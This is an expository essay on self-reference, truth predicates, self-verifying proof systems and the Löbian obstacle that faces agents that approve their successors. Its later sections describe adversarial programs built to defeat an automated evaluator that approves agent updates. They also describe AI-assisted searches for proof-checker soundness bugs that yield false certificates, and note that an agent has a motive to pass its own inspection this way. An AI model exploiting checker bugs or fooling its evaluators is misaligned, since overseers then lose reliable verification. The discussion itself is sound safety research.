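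The usual response is to give up Accuracy, Judged accuracy or Inference. *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017) keeps all three and gives up classical logic instead. For a moral agent, giving up Judged accuracy may do the least damage. Everything the agent correctly judges would still be true, but some instances of Accuracy would not be among the things it correctly judges.

### Words for sentences and words for acts

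Suppose an agent keeps a notebook of numbered moral verdicts and uses the word "correct" to assess them. For every number n, it accepts "entry n is correct" exactly when it accepts entry n. If entry 7 is "Entry 7 is not correct", the agent contradicts itself.

This example achieves self-reference with a numbered list instead of arithmetic. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) does the same with a name. Anyone may give the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which then refers to itself. So the short code of conduct that escaped incompleteness because it could not express arithmetic could still produce a liar sentence if its rules were numbered and it contained the word "correct".

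Kripke points out that a sentence can also become paradoxical by accident. Suppose the agent writes "Most entries in this notebook are incorrect", and exactly half of the other entries are incorrect. If the new entry is correct, incorrect entries are in the minority, so it is incorrect. If it is incorrect, incorrect entries are in the majority, so it is correct. With one more correct entry elsewhere in the notebook, the same sentence would simply be false, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is paradoxical.

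A word for good acts need not lead to a contradiction. Keeper, the agent from the first section that defines an act as good exactly when it keeps a promise, has a formula Good(x) that holds of the numbers of such acts. The diagonal lemma applies to this formula too, and gives a sentence D equivalent to ¬Good(⌜D⌝). Keeper can compute the code number of D and check whether it is also the number of an act that keeps a promise. If it is, D is false, and if it isn't, D is true. Self-reference alone produces no contradiction here, because nothing in Keeper's theory makes Good(⌜D⌝) equivalent to D.

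A standard for acts can still lead to inconsistency if it depends on truth. Suppose an agent holds that asserting a sentence is good exactly when the sentence is true, and applies this rule to every sentence in its language, including those containing "good". Then "it is good to assert A" is equivalent to A for every A. This is the T-schema with "good to assert" in place of "true", so the agent is inconsistent. If the agent applied the rule only to sentences without "good", this argument would not work.

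### The contrarian program

A different kind of self-reference affects programs that judge other programs. Suppose an evaluator reads the code of any program and predicts either "it will press the button" or "it will not press the button". The button releases poison, and everyone agrees that pressing it would be bad. A contrarian program takes three steps:

1. It obtains its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do.
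2. It runs the evaluator on that code.
3. It presses the button if the prediction is "it will not press the button", and otherwise stops without pressing.

Any prediction the evaluator makes about this program is false. Turing used the same device to prove that no program solves the halting problem. In his proof, a program consults a supposed halting detector and halts exactly when the detector predicts it won't. Rice's theorem extends the limit to other properties of what programs compute. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses the recursion theorem to construct adversarial candidates for an automated gate that must decide whether to approve an update from one agent to another.

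The construction assumes that the contrarian program has access to the evaluator and can finish running it before the program has to act. If the evaluator takes an hour and the program has a minute, the program never reaches step 3. The construction also assumes that the evaluator must give one of the two predictions. If it may answer "I can't certify this program", it can give that answer here, and the program will stop without pressing the button. An evaluator that certifies only what it can prove from true axioms never certifies a program that presses the button, but it will fail to certify some harmless ones.

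Whether the prediction can be correct also depends on what the program does with it. A conformist program, which does whatever the evaluator predicts, makes either prediction true. The contrarian argument applies to an agent that consults a forecast of its own behaviour only if the agent might act against the forecast.

In this example, the standard for acts is simple and undisputed. Arithmetic can express the statement "The contrarian program presses the button", which is either true or false. The difficulty is computing the answer in advance, and Tarski's theorem is not involved.

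### Undefinable and unknowable

A set of sentences is undefinable in a language if no formula of that language picks out exactly its members. It is undecidable if no program can correctly answer every question about membership. Individual members of an undefinable or undecidable set can still be known. For example, arithmetical truth is undefinable in arithmetic, but we know that 2 + 2 = 4 is true. A richer language, such as set theory's, can define arithmetical truth. The set of sentences that PA proves is definable in arithmetic but undecidable (if PA is consistent).

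Tarski's theorem concerns what can be defined, not what can be known, so the popular statement that "Tarski proved that no system can know the truth about itself" is wrong. An agent might know that tormenting a captive is wrong without having a formula that sorts all moral sentences into correct and incorrect ones. Keeper can also define the acts it calls good without knowing whether they are good.

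Some technical papers blur the same distinctions. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, states Tarski's theorem correctly, then lists undefinability among the reasons why every sufficiently expressive reasoning system leaves some logical tasks unsolved. He counts a task as solved when the system's theory proves or refutes a given sentence. The unsolved tasks in his proof come from incompleteness. Undefinability alone would not produce them, because the theory of all true arithmetical sentences solves every such task in arithmetic even though truth is undefinable in its language.

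*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) offers a "Tarski-style" proposition about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It claims that, unless the property of being AGI is trivial, no sound theory with computable axioms has a formula that it proves for exactly the agents that qualify. The argument is about decidability. Searching for proofs of the formula and of its negation would decide which agents qualify, which an earlier theorem in the paper rules out. The argument has a gap, because a theory can prove a formula in all the right cases without refuting it in all the others. For example, if PA is sound, it proves "program p halts" for exactly the programs that halt, yet no program can decide which ones do.

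### Keeping a word for "correct"

One of several ways to keep a word for correctness consistent is Tarski's, which divides the language into levels. The lowest level has no word for truth. The second adds "true₁" for sentences of the lowest, the third adds "true₂" for sentences containing "true₁", and so on. No truth predicate applies to sentences that contain it, so nobody can form the liar sentence. In the moral counterpart, "correct₁" applies to verdicts about acts and "correct₂" to judgments about those verdicts, much as an appeal court reviews trial courts' rulings but not its own. But the agent then has no single word for all its judgments, and can assess the standard at each level only from a higher one.

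Kripke objected that people cannot assign these levels in advance. Suppose John Dean asserts that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, but in Tarski's hierarchy at most one remark can apply to the other. Yet if anything else Dean has said about Watergate is true, Nixon's remark is plainly false. Two moral critics who reject all of each other's judgments would face the same problem.

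Kripke's alternative has one truth predicate and leaves some sentences without a truth value. It starts with "true" undefined for every sentence. At stage 0, sentences that don't depend on "true" get their values. At each later stage, "true" applies to the sentences that were true at the previous stage, and "false" to those that were false. Sentences keep the values they get, and eventually (after infinitely many stages, for a language with arithmetic) no more sentences get one. The language then contains its own truth predicate. Kripke calls the sentences that have a value by then "grounded".

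With "correct" in place of "true", the construction can sort a page of moral verdicts, assuming that the agent's standard already settles the first:

| Entry | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tormenting captives is wrong | Correct at stage 0 |
| 2 | Entry 1 is correct | Correct at stage 1 |
| 3 | Entry 2 is not correct | Incorrect at stage 2 |
| 4 | Entry 4 is correct | Never gets a value, but either value would be consistent |
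| 5 | Entry 5 is not correct | Never gets a value, and neither value would be consistent |

Suppose an agent checking its own values includes "All my verdicts are correct" among its verdicts. If any other verdict is incorrect, so is this one. But if all the others are correct, whether this one is correct depends only on itself, as with entry 4. The agent could consistently call it correct or incorrect, and nothing outside the sentence would settle which. The agent can avoid this by writing "All my *other* verdicts are correct", which is grounded if the other verdicts are. So Kripke's theory rules out very little self-assessment, but it shows that a standard gains no support from including an endorsement of itself.

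One drawback is that the agent cannot truly state in its own language that entry 5 is not correct, because that sentence has no value either. It needs a further language that describes the construction to state this. As Kripke put it, "The ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." If the agent's language had a word for "lacks a value", the agent could form the sentence "This sentence is either incorrect or lacks a value", and the paradox would return.

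An agent can keep classical logic if it limits the complexity of the sentences to which "correct" applies. For example, a sentence of the form "there is a number n such that…", followed by a condition that a program can check, is true exactly when a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on finds a suitable n. The claim that the search succeeds has the same form, so arithmetic can define truth for these sentences. PA has a similar predicate for each fixed limit on how often a sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is", and it proves the T-schema for sentences within the limit. A liar sentence built from one of these predicates falls outside the predicate's range, so the predicate does not apply to it and the sentence is true.

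Keeper could therefore define "correct" for all its verdicts about individual acts, and for general principles with up to, say, ten alternations. No such predicate covers the whole language, but this limitation seems small because few people would need a more complex moral principle. However, a predicate that satisfies the T-schema only restates the agent's own moral claims, and Breaker can define one as easily as Keeper can.

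The remaining approach is to express correctness with an operator instead of a predicate. Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, explains that a predicate makes a sentence out of a term, such as a name or number, whereas an operator makes a sentence out of another sentence. "Entry 7 is correct" uses a predicate, and "correctly, torment is wrong" uses an operator. The diagonal lemma needs a formula with a place for a number, so it doesn't apply to an operator. An agent with only the operator can affirm individual sentences such as "if I correctly judge that torment is wrong, then torment is wrong". But it cannot say "everything I correctly judge is true" or "the verdict I reached yesterday was correct". Kripke notes that if the agent can also generalise about propositions, paradoxes may return, depending on the facts.

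Paradox can also return when an agent learns which program it is. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander 2011) studies machines that list sentences of arithmetic with an added operator K for "I know that". It treats a machine as the set of sentences it lists, all of which are true. It shows that such a machine can know that whatever it knows is true, or know exactly which program produces its list, but not both. If it knows its program, "I know that A" becomes equivalent to "this program lists ⌜A⌝", which is a statement about the number that encodes A. The diagonal lemma then applies, and so does the Kaplan–Montague argument. Similarly, the agent that trusted the program on server 12 avoided the paradox because it didn't know that it was that program.

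A truthful machine can't know both its exact program and that it is truthful, but it can know one without the other. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it runs some program, without knowing which. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) built a truthful machine that knows its exact program but doesn't know that it is truthful. He also reported that in a group of machines arranged in a suitable order with no infinite descending sequence, every machine can know its own exact program and those of all the others, provided that it knows only the machines below it to be truthful.

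## Proof systems that certify or assume their own soundness

Some formal systems certify themselves, or come close, without violating any of these theorems. PA comes close. It has infinitely many axioms, and for every number n it proves that its first n axioms are consistent. Andrzej Mostowski showed this in 1952. The proof uses the limited truth predicates from the previous section:

1. Among the first n axioms, some axiom has the greatest complexity, measured by alternations between "for every" and "there is".
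2. PA proves that anyone with a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms could rewrite it so that the complexity of its lines stays below a fixed limit.
3. PA has a truth predicate for sentences up to that limit. It uses the predicate to prove that these axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of the rewritten proof would be true.
4. 0 = 1 is not true, so no such proof exists.

Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already follow from the first n axioms for some n. PA proves this, and it also proves "for every n, PA proves that the first n axioms are consistent". Deriving Con(PA) from these two facts would require a reflection principle, to get from "PA proves that the first n axioms are consistent" to "the first n axioms are consistent" for all n at once. For each particular n, PA can prove that the first n axioms are consistent, but it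 cannot prove the single statement "for every n, the first n axioms are consistent".

### Consistency as a list of sentences

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA doesn't need that step. His *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) replaces Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences, one for each number n, stating that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. To prove such a list, he requires a program, called a selector, that turns each n into a PA proof of the nth sentence, and a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

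He points out that mathematicians already reason this way. For example, they show that every formula is equivalent to its double negation by giving a recipe that produces a proof for any given formula, with an easy argument that the recipe always works. No single sentence of arithmetic states the general claim.

Artemov's selector takes a proof D, finds the most complex formula in it, and picks a truth predicate that covers formulas of that complexity. It then writes a PA proof that the axioms in D are true and that each step preserves truth, so D does not end in 0 = 1. PA can verify that this works for every D. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

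The construction is correct, but it's less clear what it achieves. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) takes no side on this but proves a relevant theorem. For any property that a program can check, T has a selector proof that all numbers have the property exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then all numbers have it". If the property is "does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T", the condition becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which every theory proves.

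So there is always a selector, and a simple one is enough. Given D, it checks whether D is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If not, it writes out the check as a proof. If so, T proves a contradiction, from which anything follows, so the selector uses it to prove that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. PA can verify that this selector succeeds for T without having to decide whether T is consistent.

Artemov rejects this selector as contrived. He first requires an ordinary mathematical argument for consistency, which would fail for an inconsistent theory. He uses the formal version only to confirm that the argument needs no axioms from outside the theory. He seems right to add that defenders of the usual view also rely on informal judgment when they dismiss the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's predicate.

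But his own selector would also work for PA with a false axiom added. The enlarged theory proves that the false axiom is true, because it proves the axiom itself. The remaining steps work as before, even if the new axiom contradicts the old ones. The informal argument fails, because it states that all the axioms are true. Artemov's method therefore assumes, outside the formal proof, that the axioms are true. If Breaker used the method, one step would prove that "an act is good exactly when it breaks a promise" is true.

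Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is the wrong formula because it expresses more than PA's consistency. Some structures satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain elements other than 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "for every x" in Con(PA) covers those elements too. If PA is consistent, then in some of these structures one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it codes no actual proof.

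One can reply that the same holds of every "for every number" statement in PA, and mathematicians normally take such statements to be about the ordinary numbers. On that reading, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent, as Artemov accepts. His standard also counts Goodstein's theorem as provable in PA, because PA has a selector proof of it. The theorem, which says that a certain kind of number sequence always reaches zero, is a textbook example of a truth that PA can't prove in the usual sense.

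Even by this standard, PA cannot certify every theory we expect to be consistent. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, then by Gadsby's theorem PA would also prove that PA + Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

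### Arithmetics that assume their own consistency

Dan Willard's theories each prove a single sentence that states their own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to them because they contain too little arithmetic. Willard began publishing on these theories in 1993, and *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) brings the work together.

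In a typical version, the theory proves that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product. It can multiply particular numbers, and it can include, suitably reworded, every theorem of PA that attributes a checkable property to all numbers. But it does not guarantee that large numbers exist. Starting from 2, doubling ten times gives 2,048, whereas squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Gödel's argument requires the theory to show that for any proof there is a longer proof about it. Roughly, without proving that products always exist, the theory cannot show that there are numbers large enough to code those longer proofs.

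The certificate is a self-referential axiom that Willard adds to his theories. It amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms, including this one". Adding such an axiom to PA would make the theory inconsistent, by the second incompleteness theorem. Willard had to use ordinary mathematics outside his weaker theories to show that they remain consistent with the axiom added.

How much the certificate covers depends on how much arithmetic the theory gives up. Some proof systems don't allow lemmas, which are intermediate results that a proof establishes and then uses. Anything provable with lemmas is also provable without them, but the proof may be enormously longer, and a weak theory can't show that the longer proof exists. The theory may therefore rule out lemma-free proofs of 0 = 1 without ruling out proofs that use lemmas.

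| What the theory proves about numbers | What it can certify about itself |
|---|---|
| Any two numbers have a product | Neither kind of consistency |
| Any two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product | No lemma-free proof leads to a contradiction |
| Not even that every number has a successor | No ordinary proof leads to a contradiction |

The top row includes Robinson's Q. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) cites Willard's earlier proof that the second incompleteness theorem holds for Q even when consistency means only that no lemma-free proof ends in a contradiction.

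An agent with either Keeper's or Breaker's values could reason in one of these theories and believe that the theory is consistent, provided it gave up some general claims about large numbers.

### Proof checkers that check themselves

Programmers face a practical version of the problem. A proof assistant is a program for writing formal proofs, and its kernel is the small part that checks them. If the kernel has a bug, it might accept a proof of something false.

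In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used the proof assistant HOL Light to check a model of its own kernel, about 400 lines of code. Its logic, HOL, includes an axiom stating that there are infinitely many individuals. Because of Gödel's theorem, he did not try to prove the consistency of HOL in HOL. He proved two nearby results:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
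- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

Without the axiom of infinity, a model with one individual satisfies the other axioms. There are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, sixteen functions from those four to truth values, and so on. Each collection is finite, so all of them fit inside one infinite set, which HOL can prove exists. With the axiom of infinity, the model needs a set large enough to hold the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, but HOL cannot, so Harrison assumed it.

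Harrison thought the results were useful because almost all past implementation bugs in HOL Light and related systems involved renaming variables. Those bugs would have produced a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so checking the weakened system would have caught them. But the proof did not cover the rules for introducing definitions, modelled some features of the programming language only loosely, and assumed that the compiler, operating system and hardware worked correctly. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later added the rules for definitions and verified an implementation of the kernel written in the programming language CakeML.

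Mario Carneiro is attempting something similar for Lean, the proof assistant that mathematicians now use for a large shared library called Mathlib. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean, that could check all of Mathlib. Proving the new kernel correct was then mostly future work. The goal, as Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, stated it in a conference abstract, was a theorem that whenever the checker assigns a type to an expression, Lean's rules justify that type. (In Lean, checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type.)

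According to the abstract of Carneiro's talk *Lean4Lean* (2026), by January 2026 he had verified large parts of the checker, but nobody had formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound. In the fuller paper that followed, also titled *Lean4Lean*, he reports that the main body of the checker meets its specification, assuming some conjectures about Lean's rules that he has not yet proved. The verification does not yet cover inductive types (the mechanism for defining things like numbers and lists) or the function that adds new definitions and theorems.

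Carneiro doesn't expect Lean to prove its own soundness outright, because of Gödel's theorem. He plans to formalise his earlier pen-and-paper argument that Lean is consistent if standard set theory is consistent with the existence of certain very large infinite sets. As in Harrison's stronger result, the extra assumption is about which sets exist.

The work has uncovered a bug in Lean's kernel. To save time, the kernel stored with each expression a number showing which variables were still unbound, but gave that number a field of only 20 bits. A deep enough expression overflowed the field, and the kernel then treated the expression as if it had no unbound variables, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug when he tried and failed to prove the shortcut correct.

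Lean's developers fixed the bug, but Carneiro's verification still depends on an assumption that he calls unsound. It assumes that the stored number equals the true one. The true number has no upper limit, but Lean can prove that the stored number is always below 2²⁰. The two numbers never differ when the checker runs, but because the assumption contradicts what Lean can prove, one could in principle use it to prove any checker correct, including a faulty one.

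In July 2026 a different bug let Lean accept a proof of a contradiction, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel's treatment of inductive types. According to the developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean4Lean had the same bug because Carneiro had copied that part from the original kernel and had not yet verified it. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting a separate bug.

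### What a self-certificate is worth

If we doubt whether a theory T is consistent, a proof of Con(T) in T should not reassure us, because an inconsistent theory would prove Con(T) too. If T meets the hypotheses of Gödel's second theorem, such a proof would show that T is inconsistent.

One of Willard's theories can be consistent and prove its own consistency. But a badly designed theory with the same self-referential axiom could also prove its own consistency in one line, even if it were inconsistent. We need Willard's consistency proof, which is carried out outside the theory, to tell the two apart. Once we have that proof, the theory's proof of its own consistency gives us no further reason to believe it is consistent.

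Self-checking can still give evidence when the check might fail. Carneiro's attempt to verify the shortcut failed, which led him to a bug. If it had succeeded, that would have been some evidence that the code was correct, because most bugs don't make it easy to prove a faulty program correct. Harrison reasoned similarly that an error which had never surfaced elsewhere was unlikely to surface in the consistency proof.

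His reasoning assumes that nobody is looking for such an error. Someone who wants a false certificate can search for a bug that yields one, and AI has made the search easier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, for finding another soundness bug a few days before the fix for Kumar's. An agent that wanted to pass its own inspection would also have a reason to search. Harrison's other safeguard was to export the proof to a different proof assistant, but the nanoda case shows that a determined search can defeat two checkers at once.

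A successful check also establishes only the property that was checked. A perfectly verified kernel would not settle the disagreement between Keeper and Breaker about promises, because both already reason by the same rules.

### Accepting soundness without proof

An agent can instead add a statement of its theory's soundness as a new axiom, as in the step from T to T⁺, and repeat the step to produce a sequence of theories. Turing studied such sequences in 1939, with statements of consistency as the added axioms. He extended them past infinitely many steps by combining all the earlier theories into one and continuing from there.

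Turing showed that if a program can check whether any given number has property P, and every number does, then some sequence of theories built by repeatedly adding consistency statements proves "every number has P" one step after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that if the sequences add reflection principles instead, then for every true sentence of arithmetic, some sequence eventually proves it.

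These results don't offer a way around incompleteness, because they depend on how one describes the sequence. An infinite stage needs a program to list its axioms, and many programs produce the same list. Turing chose one that lists the usual axioms while testing P on 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it found a counterexample, it would also list the axioms of the next stage, which include the statement that the present stage is consistent.

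The next stage can therefore prove that P has no counterexample. If P had one, the previous stage would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. But the new axiom states that the previous stage is consistent. This proof is correct, but we can rely on the new axiom only if P has no counterexample, which is what we wanted to find out. Repeatedly adding such axioms doesn't tell an agent which description to choose.

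Some philosophers go further and hold the implicit commitment thesis, which says that accepting a theory already commits us to its soundness. On this view, anyone who accepts PA is committed to its reflection principle, even though PA does not prove it. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) describes an argument for the thesis from two principles. Roughly, the first is that our commitments don't change when we restate a theory in an equivalent form, and the second is that if we accept a family of axioms, one for each number, we are committed to the claim that all of them hold.

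The argument starts from the fact that, for any particular D and any sentence A, PA proves "if D is a proof of A, then A", just as it does for all proofs up to a fixed length. Adding all these conditionals to PA as axioms therefore doesn't change what it proves, so by the first principle our commitments stay the same. By the second principle, we are committed to "for every D, if D is a proof of A, then A", which is □A → A. If A may also mention an arbitrary number, the same argument gives a stronger form called uniform reflection.

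PA proves each conditional separately but cannot always prove the single statement that all of them hold. Similarly, PA proves that each of its finite parts is consistent but cannot prove Con(PA). The second principle simply assumes the general statement.

The philosopher Walter Dean objected in 2015 that someone can have a principled reason to accept a theory and go no further. William Tait, for example, identified finitism, the view that mathematics should avoid completed infinite totalities, with what one can prove in PRA. Such a finitist can accept every theorem of PRA but has no finitist grounds for the general claim that PRA is sound. Daniel Isaacson similarly held that PA captures exactly the truths we can see from our understanding of the natural numbers alone. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent, given PA, to the principle Gentzen used to prove PA consistent, extended to every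 formula of arithmetic, and Isaacson would regard that principle as going beyond arithmetic. If the thesis were right, neither Tait's position nor Isaacson's would be stable.

Dean's objection seems to work against the claim that merely accepting a theory commits someone to reflection. But most people who accept PA do so because they think its axioms are true of the numbers. Since anything proved from true axioms is also true, they already have a good reason to accept reflection. That reason comes from their belief in the axioms, so it cannot also be evidence for the axioms.

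### Endorsing one's own values

An agent that believes its axioms, including those about values, has a good reason to take the step from T to T⁺, and this applies to Breaker as much as to Keeper. Breaker can repeat the step through every stage of a Turing or Feferman sequence, and every theory in the sequence will still contain the axiom that breaking promises is good.

The implicit commitment thesis would make this step obligatory for both agents, because accepting their values while doubting what follows from them would be inconsistent with their commitments. An agent can stay coherent in two ways. Suppose Keeper proves that it is good to keep a promise to help with a murder. It can accept the conclusion, or it can decide that its axiom about promises was too simple. Reflection establishes that the conclusion is true if the axioms are, but it doesn't determine whether Keeper should accept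 the conclusion or revise the axiom.

People often revise their moral principles, and much less often revise the axioms of arithmetic. An agent that holds its values provisionally may therefore have good reason not to go from accepting them to asserting that they are sound. If it is 99.9% confident in each of 1,000 moral verdicts, and its errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. It can reasonably accept each verdict and still deny that they are all correct.

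## A theorem-proving agent that builds its successor

An agent that cannot prove its own soundness can still act on each proof as it finds it. Deciding whether to build another agent is harder, because the builder must judge proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. Yudkowsky called it an early draft in his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

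They treated an AI that rewrites its own code as a special case of an agent that builds a successor, in effect handing its hardware over to the new version. They wanted agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. Such agents are called "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

### Acting only on proof

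The parent is called A1 and the successor A0, with the numbers running downwards because the agents turn out to get weaker. Both have the same goal, G, which they either achieve or don't. Each agent may perform an act only if it has proved that the act leads either to G or to a harmless default outcome, in which nothing important changes.

Suppose an agent can enter numbers in two registers. It gains $20 if the numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and loses $1,000 if they don't. Leaving the registers alone costs nothing. A guess is worth making only if it has more than a 98% chance of being right, so it makes sense to require a proof. The agent can prove by arithmetic that 2 and 6 are correct, so it may enter them. It may not enter 3 and 5, whose product is 15.

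Suppose that A1 can leave the registers to A0, which might be a faster machine. Building A0 is also an act, so under the same rule A1 may build it only if A1 has proved that doing so leads to G or to the default.

A1 can read A0's code. It doesn't know which numbers A0 will enter, but it can check that the part of A0 that writes to the registers does so only when it receives a valid proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

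Suppose both agents use the same theory T, and let Safe(b) stand for "if A0 does b, the outcome is G or the default". A1 would like to reason as follows:

1. If A0 does nothing, the outcome is the default.
2. If A0 does some act b, then it has a proof of Safe(b) in T. In symbols, □Safe(b).
3. Whatever T proves is true, so Safe(b) is true.
4. A0 does b and Safe(b) is true, so the outcome is G or the default.
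5. Either way, building A0 leads to G or to the default.

A1 can prove lines 1 and 2 by inspecting A0 and its surroundings, and lines 4 and 5 are simple logic. But line 3 needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every act b. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) uses conditionals of this form to define trust between proof systems. One system trusts another about a sentence if it proves that the sentence is true whenever the other system proves it. By Löb's theorem, T can trust itself about Safe(b) only if it already proves Safe(b).

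Adding line 3 to T as an axiom so that A1 could trust A0 would make things worse, because it would remove the safeguard A1 was relying on. Like the self-trusting theory U in the section on Löb's theorem, T would then prove every act acceptable, including entering 3 and 5. A0 uses T too, so it could find the proof, enter 3 and 5 and lose $1,000.

Without line 3, A1 has no proof that building A0 is safe, so by its own rule it doesn't build A0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. But if T is sound, A0 never enters a wrong pair. Someone reasoning outside T can see this, but A1 can't prove it.

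The obstacle even prevents A1 from approving an exact copy of itself. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses the same problem using a machine that will activate a second machine only if it can trust the second to achieve G. Weaver points out that an agent planning to change its own code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

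A stronger successor is no easier to approve. Suppose A0 uses a stronger theory, and T can prove that this theory includes all of T's theorems. If A1 trusted the stronger theory's proofs, it would also have to trust T's proofs, and Löb's theorem would apply as before. So an agent of this kind cannot approve an improvement to its own axioms.

### A line of ever weaker successors

A1 can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Suppose A0 uses T₀, which is PA, and A1 uses T₁, which is T₀ plus its reflection principle, in the uniform version that covers every act at once. Line 3 then becomes "whatever T₀ proves is true". This is an axiom of T₁, so A1 can complete the argument and build A0. But A0 cannot approve a successor that uses T₀, let alone T₁. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states the general result that an agent can trust only a reasoning system strictly weaker than its own.

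A designer could start with a stronger theory. T₂ is T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on, so an agent that uses T₁₀₀ can begin a line of 100 successors that ends with one using PA. The agent using PA might still approve a successor that had only some of PA's axioms, but each generation from then on would give up part of ordinary arithmetic.

A line of agents still ends if it starts above all the finite levels. Let T_ω combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. An agent that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, but it must pick one. If it picks the theory with subscript one million, only a million steps remain before PA. The subscript ω is an ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, so ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, however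 large the first ordinal is, so a line of agents whose theories move down the ordinals must also end.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used Goodstein sequences to show what an agent loses on the way down. To form one, write a number in base 2, with any exponents also in base 2. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. The sequence that starts from 4 begins like this:

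| Base | Number | The number written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence reaches 0 after about 3 × 2^402,653,211 steps, a number with more than 120 million digits.

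Changing the base leaves the ordinal in the last column unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it. Since the ordinals decrease at every step, the sequence must end. The same argument works for every starting number.

For each particular starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. In 1982, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove the general statement that every Goodstein sequence does. T₁ can, because PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0", and the reflection principle for PA turns this into the general statement. Adding only Con(PA) to PA would not be enough. According to *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), Goodstein had found a number-theoretic equivalent of Gentzen's earlier result that PA cannot prove a certain principle of induction along the ordinals, but he put little emphasis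 on it.

Suppose that achieving G means switching on a machine that computes the Goodstein sequence from any number a customer enters, and that the machine must always finish. A1, using T₁, can prove that it will, so it can switch the machine on. A0, using PA, cannot prove this, so it has to leave the machine off even though it has the same goal as its parent.

How much this would matter in practice is debatable. Engineers rarely need theorems as strong as Goodstein's, and a designer could begin with a trillion levels. An AI that rewrote itself a thousand times a day would take more than two million years to use them up.

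But the countdown doesn't depend on how good the successors are. At every level, an agent rejects an exact copy of itself and accepts a less capable agent. Two agents at the same level cannot trust each other's proofs either. The levels could also run out faster than this calculation suggests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued in *Embedded Agency* that, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, building a successor that shares its goals is not fundamentally different from keeping its own goals the same over time. If so, an agent might use up a level whenever a plan depended on what its future self would prove. A long countdown would postpone the problem without explaining how a reasoner can properly rely on another just like it.

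### Trust without prediction

A1 could avoid the obstacle by working out exactly what A0 will do. For example, it could solve the puzzle itself and build an A0 that can do nothing but enter 2 and 6. A1 could prove that this device is safe without relying on A0's proofs. But A1 would have done all the thinking itself, so building a better thinker would have been pointless.

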